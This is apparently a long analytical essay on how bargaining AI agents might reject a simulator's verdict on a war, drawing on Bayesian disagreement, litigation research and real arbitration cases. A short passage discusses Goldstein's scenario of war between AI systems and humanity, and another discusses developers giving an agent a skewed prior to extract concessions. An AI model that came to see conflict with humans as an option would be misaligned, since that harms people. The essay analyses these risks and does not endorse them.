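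Someone who searches with a hostile motive can still reach an accurate conclusion. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports an experiment in which people looked up a piece of misinformation online. Searching made them less likely to believe it on average, whatever goal the experimenters had given them. Belief fell most among people who were inclined to believe it and had been told to search for a particular conclusion. B might likewise set out to discredit the simulation and end up persuaded that it was sound. A can't tell whether this has happened, because B still chooses what to report.

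#### What a reported fault proves

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives an example of how much the choice matters. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favors heads is 8/9. If the speaker reports every head and leaves out the tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 1/17. The listener has to consider both whether the report is true and what rule led the speaker to make it.

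Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is *slanted*, meaning that it errs against B by more than the cost of fighting. Any large model has faults, so B will find some if it looks long enough. Suppose also that checking one randomly chosen assumption has a 5 percent chance of exposing a fault that hurts B if the model is slanted, and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. B then shows A a real fault. The strength of this evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability that B could produce such a fault if the model is slanted, divided by the probability that it could if the model isn't.

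| Checks B made | Chance of finding a fault if slanted | Chance if not slanted | Likelihood ratio | A's new probability that the model is slanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.50 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 1.93 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 22% |

A fault found in one random check would be fairly good evidence, but the same fault found after a hundred checks is almost no evidence, because B would very likely have found one anyway.

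A can learn more from the number of faults if it knows how hard B looked. If B made 100 checks and reports everything that helps it, five faults would raise A's probability that the model is slanted from 20 to 56 percent. Two faults would lower it to 7 percent, since a slanted model would probably have yielded more. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes this point about arguments in general. If people hear only selected arguments, a weak one against a claim can rationally make them more confident of the claim. Likewise, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay says that belief in the advocate's claim should rise if the case is better than an advocate could make from balanced evidence, and fall if it is worse.

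B therefore has a reason to hide how much it searched. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sender who can leave out evidence and a receiver who can't tell how much the sender had. A nearly optimal strategy for the sender is to make an inflated claim and disclose evidence that looks as it would if the claim were true. Here, B would claim that the model is slanted, show A five faults, and say that it made 100 checks. But if B had actually made 250 checks, it would find five faults on average even if the model weren't slanted.

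Selected evidence is sometimes more informative than random evidence. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a random observation with one who sees the highest of a known number. The selected observation is more informative with normally distributed noise and less informative with exponential noise. This is because the largest values bunch together under normal noise, so even a small departure from the expected maximum is informative, while under exponential noise they stay spread out. A might learn more from B's worst fault out of 100 than from a fault picked at random, if it knew that there were 100 and that enormous faults don't turn up by luck. In a model of a war, one missing mechanism can change the result completely, so the condition about enormous faults looks doubtful.

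A would be wrong to ignore the faults B reports just because B selected them. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. If B shows that the program miscounted B's ships, the count is wrong whoever found the mistake. But repairing only some of the faults can make a sound verdict worse. Suppose the model contains six faults, three against each side, and each shifts the verdict by 0.02. If A and B repair only the three that B reports, B's verdict rises from 0.30 to 0.36, although repairing all six would have left it at 0.30. A therefore needs to search for faults itself, and a later section considers terms that would let it.

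#### Shopping for a better model

B could also leave the agreed simulation alone and build others. Suppose B's true chance of winning is 0.30, the agreed simulation estimates it exactly, and each new model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. One new model has a 16 percent chance of putting B above its break-even point of 0.40. If B builds three and believes the most favorable, the chance is 40 percent. With thirty models it is 99 percent, and the most favorable one gives B about 0.50 on average.

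*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even to people who don't want to fool themselves. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior before comparing the options, much as in the correction of a low verdict above.

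The comparison fits a B that picks among models, but it fits less well when B simply chooses between fighting and settling. As the true values of Smith and Winkler's options move apart, the chooser picks the best one almost regardless of the errors, and the disappointment shrinks. It falls to 0.54 when the options are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. (These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007, after a reader noticed that a faulty simulation had made the disappointment look too small.)

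B's disappointment instead grows with the cost, because a higher cost makes the case for settling clearer, and B then fights only if it has made a larger mistake. When the verdict is accurate and the cost is 0.10, a B that trusts only its own estimate fights 16 percent of the time, and in those cases it has overestimated its chance by 0.15 on average. At a cost of 0.20, it fights only 2 percent of the time, but the average overestimate is 0.24.

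### What A can infer from a rejection

A can't tell from B's rejection alone whether B knows of a strength that the simulator missed, has overestimated itself, or is bluffing for a larger share.

Suppose the verdict gives B a 0.30 chance of winning. Before B responds, A thinks there is a 15 percent chance that B has a hidden strength that raises its true chance to 0.50. Otherwise the verdict is correct. If B has the hidden strength, it always rejects the verdict. Without it, B rejects 8 percent of the time because it overestimates itself and another 20 percent of the time as a bluff. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. A therefore expects a rejection with a probability of about 0.39, and after receiving one, it should believe the following.

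| Explanation | Probability after a rejection | B's true chance | Will B fight if A refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength | 39% | 0.50 | yes |
| Honest error | 18% | 0.30 | yes |
| Bluff | 44% | 0.30 | no |

A's estimate of B's chance rises only from 0.33 to about 0.38, because in most rejections B is no stronger than the verdict implied. An acceptance is more informative in this example, since it shows that B has no hidden strength.

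A's next decision depends less on whether B is right than on whether B will fight. A mistaken B threatens the settlement as much as a strong one does, although A would do better in a war against the mistaken B. Suppose A can either hold to the verdict or raise B's share to 0.40, which is enough to satisfy even a strong B. A keeps 0.60 if it raises B's share but expects only about 0.57 if it refuses, because the 0.70 it gets from bluffers doesn't make up for what it loses when B fights. So A should raise B's share once B has rejected the model.

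But if B knows that A will give way, every B will object, and A will always get 0.60. An A that could commit in advance to refusing all objections would average about 0.65, even though it would sometimes fight a B that was telling the truth. About a third of its wars would be against a B that was merely mistaken.

A would like to find out which explanation is right by asking B for its evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) notes that much of the research on disclosure, going back to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, concerns the sceptical inference people should draw from silence. If B could show its evidence without losing anything and doesn't, A should assume that the evidence is poor. This reasoning works for a miscounted ship but not for a secret flaw in A's software, which even a strong B has reason to keep quiet about.

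### The evidence from lawsuits

Disputes that end in court offer some evidence on which of these explanations is common. A plaintiff and a defendant can settle, as A and B can, and a trial costs both of them money. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the cases that reach trial are therefore not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025) review their model and later research on it in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

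In the model, each case is a point on a line. In a negligence case, for example, the point shows how careless the defendant was. The plaintiff wins if the point is at or beyond a fixed legal standard. Both parties know the standard, but each observes the point with an independent, normally distributed error and estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning from that observation. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than the extra cost of a trial divided by the damages. This is the same condition under which no division of the stakes would satisfy both A and B.

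The model predicts that close cases are the most likely to go to trial. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly at the standard and gives itself a 50 percent chance of winning. If the defendant's reading is one standard deviation lower, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent, a difference of 34 points. If the plaintiff's reading is instead two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant's is one lower still, their estimates are about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, a difference of only about two points. Klerman, Lee and Liu, in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, find that close cases remain more likely to go to trial when the parties' information is correlated.

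Among predicted losers, rejections should be most common when the verdict puts a side moderately behind, and less common when it gives that side almost no chance. The earlier examples don't show this because they gave B's estimate the same spread at every level, which can't be right near 0 or 1. If the verdict gives B a 0.01 chance of winning and B thinks the simulator was somewhat unfair, B may put its chance at 0.03, which is still no reason to fight.

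Priest and Klein's best-known prediction is that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, only the closest cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win half of them. That prediction doesn't apply here. It treats each case as already decided by the facts, so near the decision standard a tiny error can make a certain loss look like a win. A war may remain a gamble even for someone who knows all the facts, and if B's chance of winning is 0.30, small errors in their estimates won't make A and B disagree much. Priest and Klein also assume that the parties settle whenever some amount would suit both, whereas the simulation's verdict sets a single division, which one disappointed side is enough to block.

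Even for lawsuits, Klerman and Lee find only modest support for the 50 percent prediction. Most studies find a different win rate at trial, though many can't test the prediction properly. The more basic claim, that trials are a selected sample, has held up well. They regard a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello as perhaps the best test. Experts read the files of settled and tried claims and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Ten percent of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that didn't.

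Doctors' private knowledge could explain that result. A doctor who knows that the treatment was sound has good reason to refuse to pay. Klerman and Lee note that in models where one party is better informed, that party wins more of the trials. They add that doctors have a reputation to protect, which could produce the same low win rate for plaintiffs. Not every study finds such selection. In contingent-fee cases in New York City, Helland, Klerman and Lee found that settlements had almost the same average and distribution as the expected awards at trial.

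The two explanations imply different win rates. Waldfogel points out in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* that as trials become rarer, the plaintiff's win rate should approach 50 percent if trials result from chance optimism, and 0 or 100 percent if they result from one party's better information.

A could try a similar test on the simulator's record. Consider the sides that were given a 0.30 chance of winning, rejected it and fought. Those relying on estimates like the ones in the first example would claim a chance of about 0.48 on average but win about 39 percent of their wars. Sides with real hidden knowledge would win as often as they claimed. Bluffers wouldn't appear in the record, because they don't fight. But A would need more than a hundred such wars to tell a 39 percent win rate from a 48 percent one.

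## Agents that start from different priors

A side may reject the simulation's verdict because it started with a different view of how far to trust the simulator, even if it has no secret strength, has reasoned correctly and is not bluffing. Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior. Without one, A and B can tell each other everything they know and still disagree.

Suppose that A and B each start out giving themselves a 0.50 chance of winning, and that the simulator names a winner instead of giving a probability. A thinks it names the right side 90 percent of the time. B thinks it does no better than a coin flip. Neither has private evidence for its view, since both have read the same code and the same test results. The simulator names A. By Bayes' rule, A's belief that it will win becomes

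> 0.50 × 0.90 / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10) = 0.90,

while B still gives itself 0.50. The two beliefs sum to 1.40. If fighting costs each side 0.10, a peaceful division requires a sum of no more than 1.20, so no division satisfies both. A needs at least 0.80 and B needs at least 0.40.

Exchanging estimates won't help. In the earlier examples, B learned something from A's estimate because it depended on what A had seen. Here B can work out A's 0.90 from A's prior and the verdict, so hearing it gives B no reason to change its mind.

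The simulation has also made peace harder. Before it ran, any division that gave A between 0.40 and 0.60 would have satisfied both sides. If it had named B as the winner instead, peace would still have been possible. A would have put its own chance of winning at 0.10 and B would have put its own at 0.50, so B would have accepted any division that left A with 0.60 or less. When the two sides start from the same odds, different levels of trust in the simulator threaten peace only if the result favors the side that trusts it more. Even then, B doesn't have to trust the simulator as much as A does. If B thought it was right at least 70 percent of the time, B would put its own chance of winning at no more than 0.30, and some division would satisfy both.

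### Whether different priors explain a war

In 2004 the political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a model of war in which two nations bargain while holding different priors about which of them would win a war fought to a decisive end. Smith and Stam treat these priors as different views of how the world works, so the nations can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

In their reply, Fey and Ramsay argued that a common prior already allows for much of this, as their six-state example shows. They also thought different priors explain very little. In their view, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is much like saying that they fight because they like to. If the priors come from education, culture or experience, they reflect differences in information, and the model should represent them that way. If the priors don't come from these, Fey and Ramsay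 ask what they could represent.

Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, answered that their approach was useful for their question of how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements in war. That is a reasonable defense of the model, since A has to deal with a B that gives itself 0.50 whether or not anyone can explain why. But A does need an explanation to choose a remedy, because disclosure can resolve B's doubts if they come from information but will achieve nothing if they come from B's prior.

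In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay later showed that a difference in priors can be hard to tell apart from a bias. They prove that for any finite game between agents with a common prior who process information imperfectly, there is a strategically equivalent game between rational agents with different priors. The reverse also holds. Two games are *strategically equivalent* if, once the states have been relabelled, every combination of actions gives each side the same expected payoff in both.

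If a favorable and an unfavorable state are equally likely at the start, the earlier B that ignores bad news still considers them equally likely when no good news comes. A fully rational B would act the same way if it had started with a 2/3 chance of a favorable state and believed that good news gets lost half the time. After hearing nothing, it would give equal weight to a favorable state with lost news (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) and an unfavorable state (1/3).

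Fey and Ramsay call the choice between the two descriptions largely a matter of taste. They prefer the description with a bias because it offers a reason for the disagreement. The equivalence means that some differences in priors are harmless in the games they study, where war occurs only if both sides choose to fight, because their theorem holds under the matching biases. The theorem does not show that these differences are harmless when one side can start the war alone.

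A can't tell from B's choices whether B is ignoring bad news or started from an unusual prior, though it might find out by reading B's source code. The difference matters because ignoring bad news is a mistake that someone could point out to B, whereas a B with an unusual prior may have made no mistake in its reasoning.

Two sides can also appear to have different priors when they use words differently. Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, show that agents with a common prior can agree to disagree if they interpret the same statement differently. For example, A might say that B has a 0.30 chance of "holding the base", meaning for a year, while B says 0.50, meaning for a month. If neither realises the phrase is ambiguous, each thinks the other has the odds wrong. Halpern and Kets also show that one can always redescribe such a case as a difference in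 priors, but can't always redescribe a difference in priors as ambiguity. A and B should therefore check their definitions before they conclude that their priors differ.

### Whether rational agents can have different priors

Aumann defended the common prior in 1998, in a reply to the economist Faruk Gul. He held that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. According to Fey and Ramsay, he showed that a common prior is the right assumption if different world views come from life experience and the agents apply the rules of conditional probability.

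Neither Gul nor the economist Stephen Morris found the case for common priors compelling. Morris (1995) points out that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, each decision maker has its own probabilities as well as its own utilities. He asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. A and B can both be rational without wanting the same things, so it isn't obvious why they must start with the same beliefs.

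The economist Robin Hanson tried to answer this by considering where priors come from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he gives the example of someone who is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that the conviction came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. It would seem irrational to keep believing that fleas sing.

In the standard models every agent always knows every agent's prior, so an agent has no way to consider how it might have received a different one. Hanson adds an earlier stage, at which an imaginary predecessor of each agent doesn't yet know which priors the agents will receive. The predecessor's beliefs are called a *pre-prior*. Hanson requires that an agent's prior be what it would get by updating its pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. For B and any event E, this *pre-rationality* condition is

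> *q*B(E, given that A receives *p*A and B receives *p*B) = *p*B(E),

where *q*B is B's pre-prior, and *p*A and *p*B are the two priors.

A's prior doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so once B's predecessor knows B's prior, it can learn nothing more about E from A's. It does learn about E from B's prior, because the condition ties the probability of E to the one B's prior assigns. B must therefore believe that it would have received a prior more favorable to E only in circumstances where E really was more likely.

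This requirement is demanding. Suppose A gives a probability of 0.90 that the simulator names the right side, and B gives 0.50. Suppose B also accepts that the simulator would be just as reliable if A and B had received each other's priors. The requirement means that B's pre-prior must give a probability of 0.50 in the actual case and 0.90 in the swapped case, but B has accepted that the two are equal. B must either adopt the same probability as A or claim that the simulator's reliability was related to which of them got which prior.

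Hanson doesn't assume that the pre-priors are common, so A and B can still disagree if they have different beliefs about how their priors arose. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he says that an agent with an uncommon prior has to believe "my prior had special origins". He thinks people can seldom justify this belief. For example, a woman may be more optimistic than her sister because of a gene she inherited by chance. She has no reason to think that she would have inherited the pessimistic gene in a worse world.

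### When both sides know how the agents were trained

People know little about why their priors differ, but the developers of A and B might have complete records of the agents' training. If both agents can read those records and find out why A trusts the simulator and B doesn't, what they should do next depends on the cause.

Hanson's argument is strongest when the agents' priors differ by chance, for example because of the random numbers that set a neural network's initial weights. Neither agent can plausibly claim that its random numbers were related to the simulator's reliability. The post *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives another example, in which a drunk programmer set the parameter that determines how optimistic an AI is.

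Hanson's condition doesn't specify which shared prior the agents should adopt. He suggests that a person's prior might reasonably reflect the average attitude of the species. Developers could measure a similar average for an AI system by training it many times with different random seeds, though this would be expensive. If A and B averaged their estimates and put the simulator's accuracy at 0.70, A would give itself a 0.70 chance of winning and B would give itself 0.30. Any division that gave A between 0.60 and 0.80 would then satisfy both.

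If the agents differ because of their training data, they have different information rather than different priors. A may have learned from many cases in which similar simulators did well, and B from cases in which they did badly. They can exchange the data, and then the results about agents with a common prior apply again.

The developers' design choices are harder to judge. Suppose A's developer set A's trust in simulators to match the results of real contests, while B's developer left B's trust to chance. A would then have good grounds to claim that its prior has better origins. But B's developer might have deliberately chosen a skeptical prior, reasoning that past contests are a poor guide to a new kind of war. Each side could then reasonably think its own developer's method better, and Hanson's argument would allow them to go on disagreeing.

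A developer could also make B distrust unfavorable simulations as a bargaining strategy, since A must then offer more to keep B from fighting. If B learns why it has this prior, it has an excellent reason to give it up, which its developer has an equally good reason to prevent.

Even an agent that knows its prior is arbitrary may see no reason to change it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example by Wei Dai in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. The robot knows this, but it can keep its belief without breaking any law of probability. Every other belief looks less accurate to the robot when it judges them using the one it has.

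B is in the same position. It estimates that fighting is worth 0.40, so if it moved to the halfway prior and accepted a share of 0.30, it would give up 0.10 by its current beliefs.

According to the post, Hanson is right that something is wrong with the robot, but Wei Dai is also right that the paper doesn't explain how to fix it. In the comments, Hanson replies that he was proposing one constraint on rationality, and that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask for all at once. This is a fair defense of the constraint, but A and B still need some such method to settle their conflict.

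It might be easier to address differing priors in advance. The post imagines a robot whose beliefs cosmic rays occasionally alter, and which is designed to repair itself when it finds evidence of the damage. Developers could similarly build agents to discount any part of their priors that the agents trace to chance, but would have to do so before knowing which agent would benefit.

### When more evidence doesn't help

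Different priors matter less if A and B can gather enough evidence and interpret it the same way. Suppose B thinks the simulator is equally likely to be 90 percent accurate or no better than a coin flip. A and B test it on ten small contests whose results they can check, and it is right nine times. That result is about 40 times as likely from a simulator that is 90 percent accurate as from a coin flip, so B becomes about 98 percent sure that the simulator is 90 percent accurate. If the simulator then names A as the winner of the war, B puts its own chance of winning at 0.11, which is close to A's view.

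The test works because both sides agree that small contests show how well the simulator would predict a war. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) study what happens without such agreement. Two people with different priors see the same infinite sequence of signals about something neither can observe directly. Earlier results showed that, under very mild conditions, the two will eventually agree if they are certain how to interpret the signals. The paper shows that they may disagree forever if they are uncertain.

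For example, A and B might hold an endless series of exercises to find out which of them is stronger, with 70 percent of the exercises pointing to A. Either A is stronger and the exercises are right 70 percent of the time, or B is stronger and the exercises are misleading, being right only 30 percent of the time. The record fits both possibilities equally well.

Suppose A thinks exercises this misleading are one ninth as likely as exercises this reliable, while B thinks the two are equally likely. If both started at even odds on which of them is stronger, A ends up 90 percent sure that A is stronger, and B stays at 50 percent. Another million exercises would only confirm the 70 percent figure, which neither side disputes.

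Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, show that agents can still hold substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals, even when their uncertainty about how those signals arise, and therefore how to read them, is vanishingly small.

Suppose A is 99 percent sure that the exercises point to the stronger side exactly 71 percent of the time, and B is 99 percent sure that the figure is exactly 70 percent. In the long run, 71 percent of the exercises point to A. A expected this if it was stronger, so it becomes almost certain that it is. The result doesn't fit B's figure whichever side is stronger, so B has to consider the possibilities to which it gave the remaining 1 percent. If it had divided that 1 percent equally between reliable exercises (right 71 percent of the time) and misleading ones (right 29 percent of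 the time), it still gives itself an even chance of being the stronger side. The disagreement would be just as large if A and B had been 99.99 percent sure of figures that differed by a hundredth of a percentage point.

The example relies on an odd feature of B's beliefs. Most agents who expected 70 percent would find 71 percent far more plausible than 29 and would side with A. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise find that small uncertainty causes lasting disagreement only under certain conditions. The larger disagreement in the first example is probably more dangerous in practice. Nobody has seen a war between AI systems, so A and B could easily differ about whether exercises are reliable or misleading.

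### Optimism about the negotiations

If B rejects the simulation's result, the two sides may negotiate a new division, and their different priors can affect these talks too. Bargaining is one of the applications that Acemoglu and colleagues consider. B may delay a settlement because it expects future evidence to persuade A.

Suppose A gives itself a 0.70 chance of winning a war and B gives itself 0.45. If war were the only alternative, both would accept a division that gave A between 0.60 and 0.65. But they could also wait a month for an exercise that would show conclusively who would win, after which the loser would concede everything. Each side would lose 0.02 by waiting, so A values waiting at 0.68 and B values it at 0.43. These values sum to 1.11, which is more than there is to divide, so no division today would satisfy both.

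The two sides' disagreement is too small to cause a war but large enough to delay a settlement, because each side loses much less by waiting than by fighting. If each side expected the other to dismiss the exercise as unreliable, neither would gain by waiting for it, and they could settle at once. As long as some division satisfies both sides, they may therefore take longer to settle a disagreement that evidence can resolve than one that it can't.

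Each side may also be too optimistic about its own bargaining position. Suppose A and B agree about the odds of war and are negotiating over the 0.20 they would save by not fighting. Each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of making the final offer tomorrow, which would let it take the whole 0.20. Each therefore expects 0.16 from waiting. Together they expect 0.32, which is more than the 0.20 available, so they won't agree today unless waiting would destroy at least three eighths of the saving.

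Now suppose there is no final offer. Each side always thinks it has an 80 percent chance of making the next offer, and each day of delay destroys 5 percent of what is left. The side that makes an offer can no longer take everything, because the other would rather wait for its own turn. Each side expects a little over 0.10 from tomorrow's talks, worth just under 0.10 after the delay. These two amounts sum to less than the 0.20 available today, so A and B agree immediately, even though the same overconfidence about a single final offer would prevent a deal today.

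### Systems built separately

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, argues that we can't expect AI agents built by different developers to have the same priors about each other's private information unless the developers coordinate. Many different priors may be reasonable, and an agent's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network. Private information is also especially hard to learn about by observation, so the agents' initial differences may persist.

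Clifton gives an example in which one agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target. The Target doesn't know whether the Threatener has committed itself to carrying out its threat. If the Target would lose 0.20 by giving in and 1 if the threat were carried out, it should give in when it thinks the chance of a commitment is above 20 percent.

The Threatener believes that the Target puts this chance at 30 percent, so it commits itself and expects to be paid. The Target actually puts it at 10 percent and refuses, so the Threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. The Target would have given in if they had shared a prior of 30 percent, and the Threatener wouldn't have committed itself if they had shared one of 10 percent.

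One commenter on Clifton's post objected that such problems arise only when agents don't know who they are dealing with. In the example, the Threatener would not have committed itself if it had known the Target's prior. Agents that can read each other's source code might avoid this mistake. But this ability would not settle the dispute over the simulator, because A and B already know each other's priors and still disagree about the odds.

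Clifton proposes that developers agree beforehand on a way to choose a common prior for the most dangerous interactions. They could agree on a formula that measures how well a probability fits the data both agents have seen, and have both agents use the one that fits best. Averaging the agents' stated beliefs instead would give them a reason to misstate those beliefs. For A and B, the formula could give a single figure for the simulator's accuracy. The developers would still have to agree on the formula and on which data were relevant, and disagreement about how to read the evidence could recur there.

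The philosopher Simon Goldstein expects the problem to be worse between AI systems and humans. His paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists reasons why the winner of such a war would be hard to predict. For example, there would be no earlier wars of the same kind to learn from, and a score on a multiple-choice test of an AI system's abilities doesn't translate into a chance of victory. He recognises that both sides can find a prediction hard without disagreeing about it, but he thinks humans and AI systems may analyse data in very different ways and so reach different predictions.

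Goldstein offers this as a possibility, without presenting evidence. AI systems that learn largely from human writing might also learn to interpret evidence much as people do. He worries more specifically that humans will be overconfident. If humans assume that AI systems can only ever be docile, they will in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. With fighting costs of 0.10 on each side, no division could then satisfy both sides unless the AI systems put their own chance at 0.20 or less.

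Goldstein recommends designing AI systems that analyse information in similar ways to humans. This should make disagreement less common, but it could also lead both sides to make the same mistakes, which are harder for either side to notice.

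## How people and language models respond to adverse predictions

The calculations so far show when a side would have reason to reject a verdict, but not how often real decision makers reject one. The closest evidence comes from people bargaining over a mock lawsuit, players in a wargame, governments that disliked the result of a procedure they had agreed to, and language models betting on their own debates. These cases all differ from a simulated settlement between AI agents in ways that affect how much A and B can learn from them.

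### Predicting a judge's award

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether taking a side changes what people expect from a neutral decision maker. They had pairs of people bargain over a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver. Both members of each pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same pages. A Texas judge had also read them and decided what the motorcyclist should get. Before bargaining, each person predicted the judge's award. If the pair failed to settle, the judge's award would apply and both would pay legal costs.

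Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the testimony. Plaintiffs in those pairs predicted awards about $18,500 higher than defendants did, and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. Other pairs learned their roles only after reading. Their predictions differed by about $7,000, and 6 percent failed to settle.

The first gap is about 0.19 of the $100,000 at stake, and the second is about 0.07. If going to court would cost each side 0.10 of that amount, a gap of 0.19 leaves almost no settlement that both would accept. Everyone read the same testimony, so private information can't explain the gaps. Different priors can't explain why the second is smaller, because the two groups differed only in when they learned their roles.

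The timing suggests that people become biased while they are reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias among experienced negotiators with real money at stake. Each side tended to compare its district with others whose salaries supported its position, much as B might look for a model that supports its estimate.

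Knowing that disagreement is expensive doesn't seem to remove people's bias toward their own side. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, but their views of a fair outcome still favored them.

A more direct remedy, requiring people to consider the weaknesses of their own case before bargaining, worked better. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) describes an experiment in which 4 percent of pairs given this instruction failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of pairs without it.

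The people in these lawsuit experiments were in B's position before the simulation runs, because they were guessing at a verdict they hadn't seen, and they couldn't reject it once it came. In an earlier example, B started at 0.60, gave equal weight to a verdict of 0.30, and reneged because it ended at 0.45. If 0.10 of B's starting estimate came from reading the evidence as an interested party, an impartial B would have started at 0.50, ended at 0.40, and complied. A bias as large as the one Babcock and Loewenstein's group measured could therefore decide whether a settlement holds, but the experiment doesn't show how much weight people would give to the verdict.

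### Overconfidence in a wargame

A 2006 experiment by Dominic Johnson and colleagues comes closer to a decision to fight. Before playing a wargame, about 200 people each predicted their rank among all the players. Accurate predictions would average about 100.

On average, players who went on to start wars had expected to finish 60th, and those who avoided war had expected to finish 75th. Both groups were overconfident by more than the 15-place difference between them. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, but among players of the same sex, testosterone levels didn't predict how well someone expected to do.

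The result fits the earlier argument that a side choosing to fight has probably overestimated itself. It doesn't establish that confidence caused the attacks, because players who already planned to attack might have expected to do well for that reason. The players also predicted their overall rank rather than their chance of winning a particular war, and none received a forecast that might have changed their minds.

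### A drought model that gave the wrong answer

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union. The two parties agreed to use a computer model, which they had adapted to Malawi together, to determine whether the insurer owed a payment.

*The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid that is very critical of the scheme, explains how the model worked. It used satellite data on rainfall to estimate whether a chosen crop had received enough water. If the crop hadn't, the model estimated how many people the shortage would affect and how much it would cost to help them. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million and would receive up to $30 million if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected.

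A severe drought followed. In May 2016 the government, with support from UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's estimate was 20,594, so the insurer owed nothing. The model also placed all of those people in two central districts, but field studies found that the south had suffered most.

The government disputed the result and the insurer investigated. According to African Risk Capacity (2016), the first checks found that the program had performed as expected given its inputs and that the satellite data agreed with measurements from the ground. The insurer and researchers from a Malawian university then surveyed households and found that many farmers had switched to a maize variety that matures in 90 days, while the model assumed one that takes 120 to 140 days. The rain that season had come at especially bad times for the faster variety.

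According to Reeves, the faster variety made up about 60 percent of the maize planted. Correcting this one assumption raised the model's count from about 20,000 people to 2 million, and the insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million. Few parties would tolerate an error that large, but both sides had accepted the false assumption, and rerunning the program wouldn't have revealed it.

#### What remained in dispute

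The corrected count was still less than a third of the government's estimate. Reeves cautions that the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but he argues that the model left out important mechanisms, such as the effect of poor harvests on food prices and the way earlier floods and droughts had left people with less to fall back on. The insurer maintained that the model was sound and blamed the data that countries supply. VOA reported that the insurer rejected ActionAid's findings. The two sides agreed on one fault and on a payment, but not on whether to trust the model.

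They also had no agreed way to handle the objection. The insurer confirmed to Reeves that there was no procedure for reviewing a payout decision. A senior Malawian official told him that the insurer's staff had refused a review, so the government had to take its case to the board. In September a newspaper quoted the finance minister as saying the parties had agreed on $4 million, which Reeves took as a sign of haggling. The insurer denied any negotiation and said the parties had only agreed to change the crop in the policy.

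The delay greatly reduced the value of the money. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and begin distributing food by August, but the payment arrived in January 2017. Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season. A week before the payout became public, the German government, one of the insurer's financial backers, said it didn't want to create a precedent for renegotiating payouts when a policy's conditions hadn't been met.

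Malawi objected to a verdict that went against it, and it was right. But it had an advantage that B would lack. The drought happened regardless of the model's result, so everyone could compare that result with the number of people who needed food. A and B can't check their simulation against the real outcome unless they fight. Malawi also couldn't take the money by force. It could complain in public or leave the scheme, and either response gave the insurer a reason to investigate without putting the insurer in danger.

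### An award that Argentina declared void

In the Beagle Channel dispute, the side that rejected the verdict could have gone to war. Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at the southern tip of South America. In 1971 they agreed to arbitration by five judges from the International Court of Justice, whose decision the British government could ratify or reject but not alter. According to *The Beagle Channel Affair* (Himmelreich, 1979), the judges deliberated for nearly six years and in February 1977 unanimously awarded all three islands to Chile. The two countries had nine months from the official notification in May to carry out the award.

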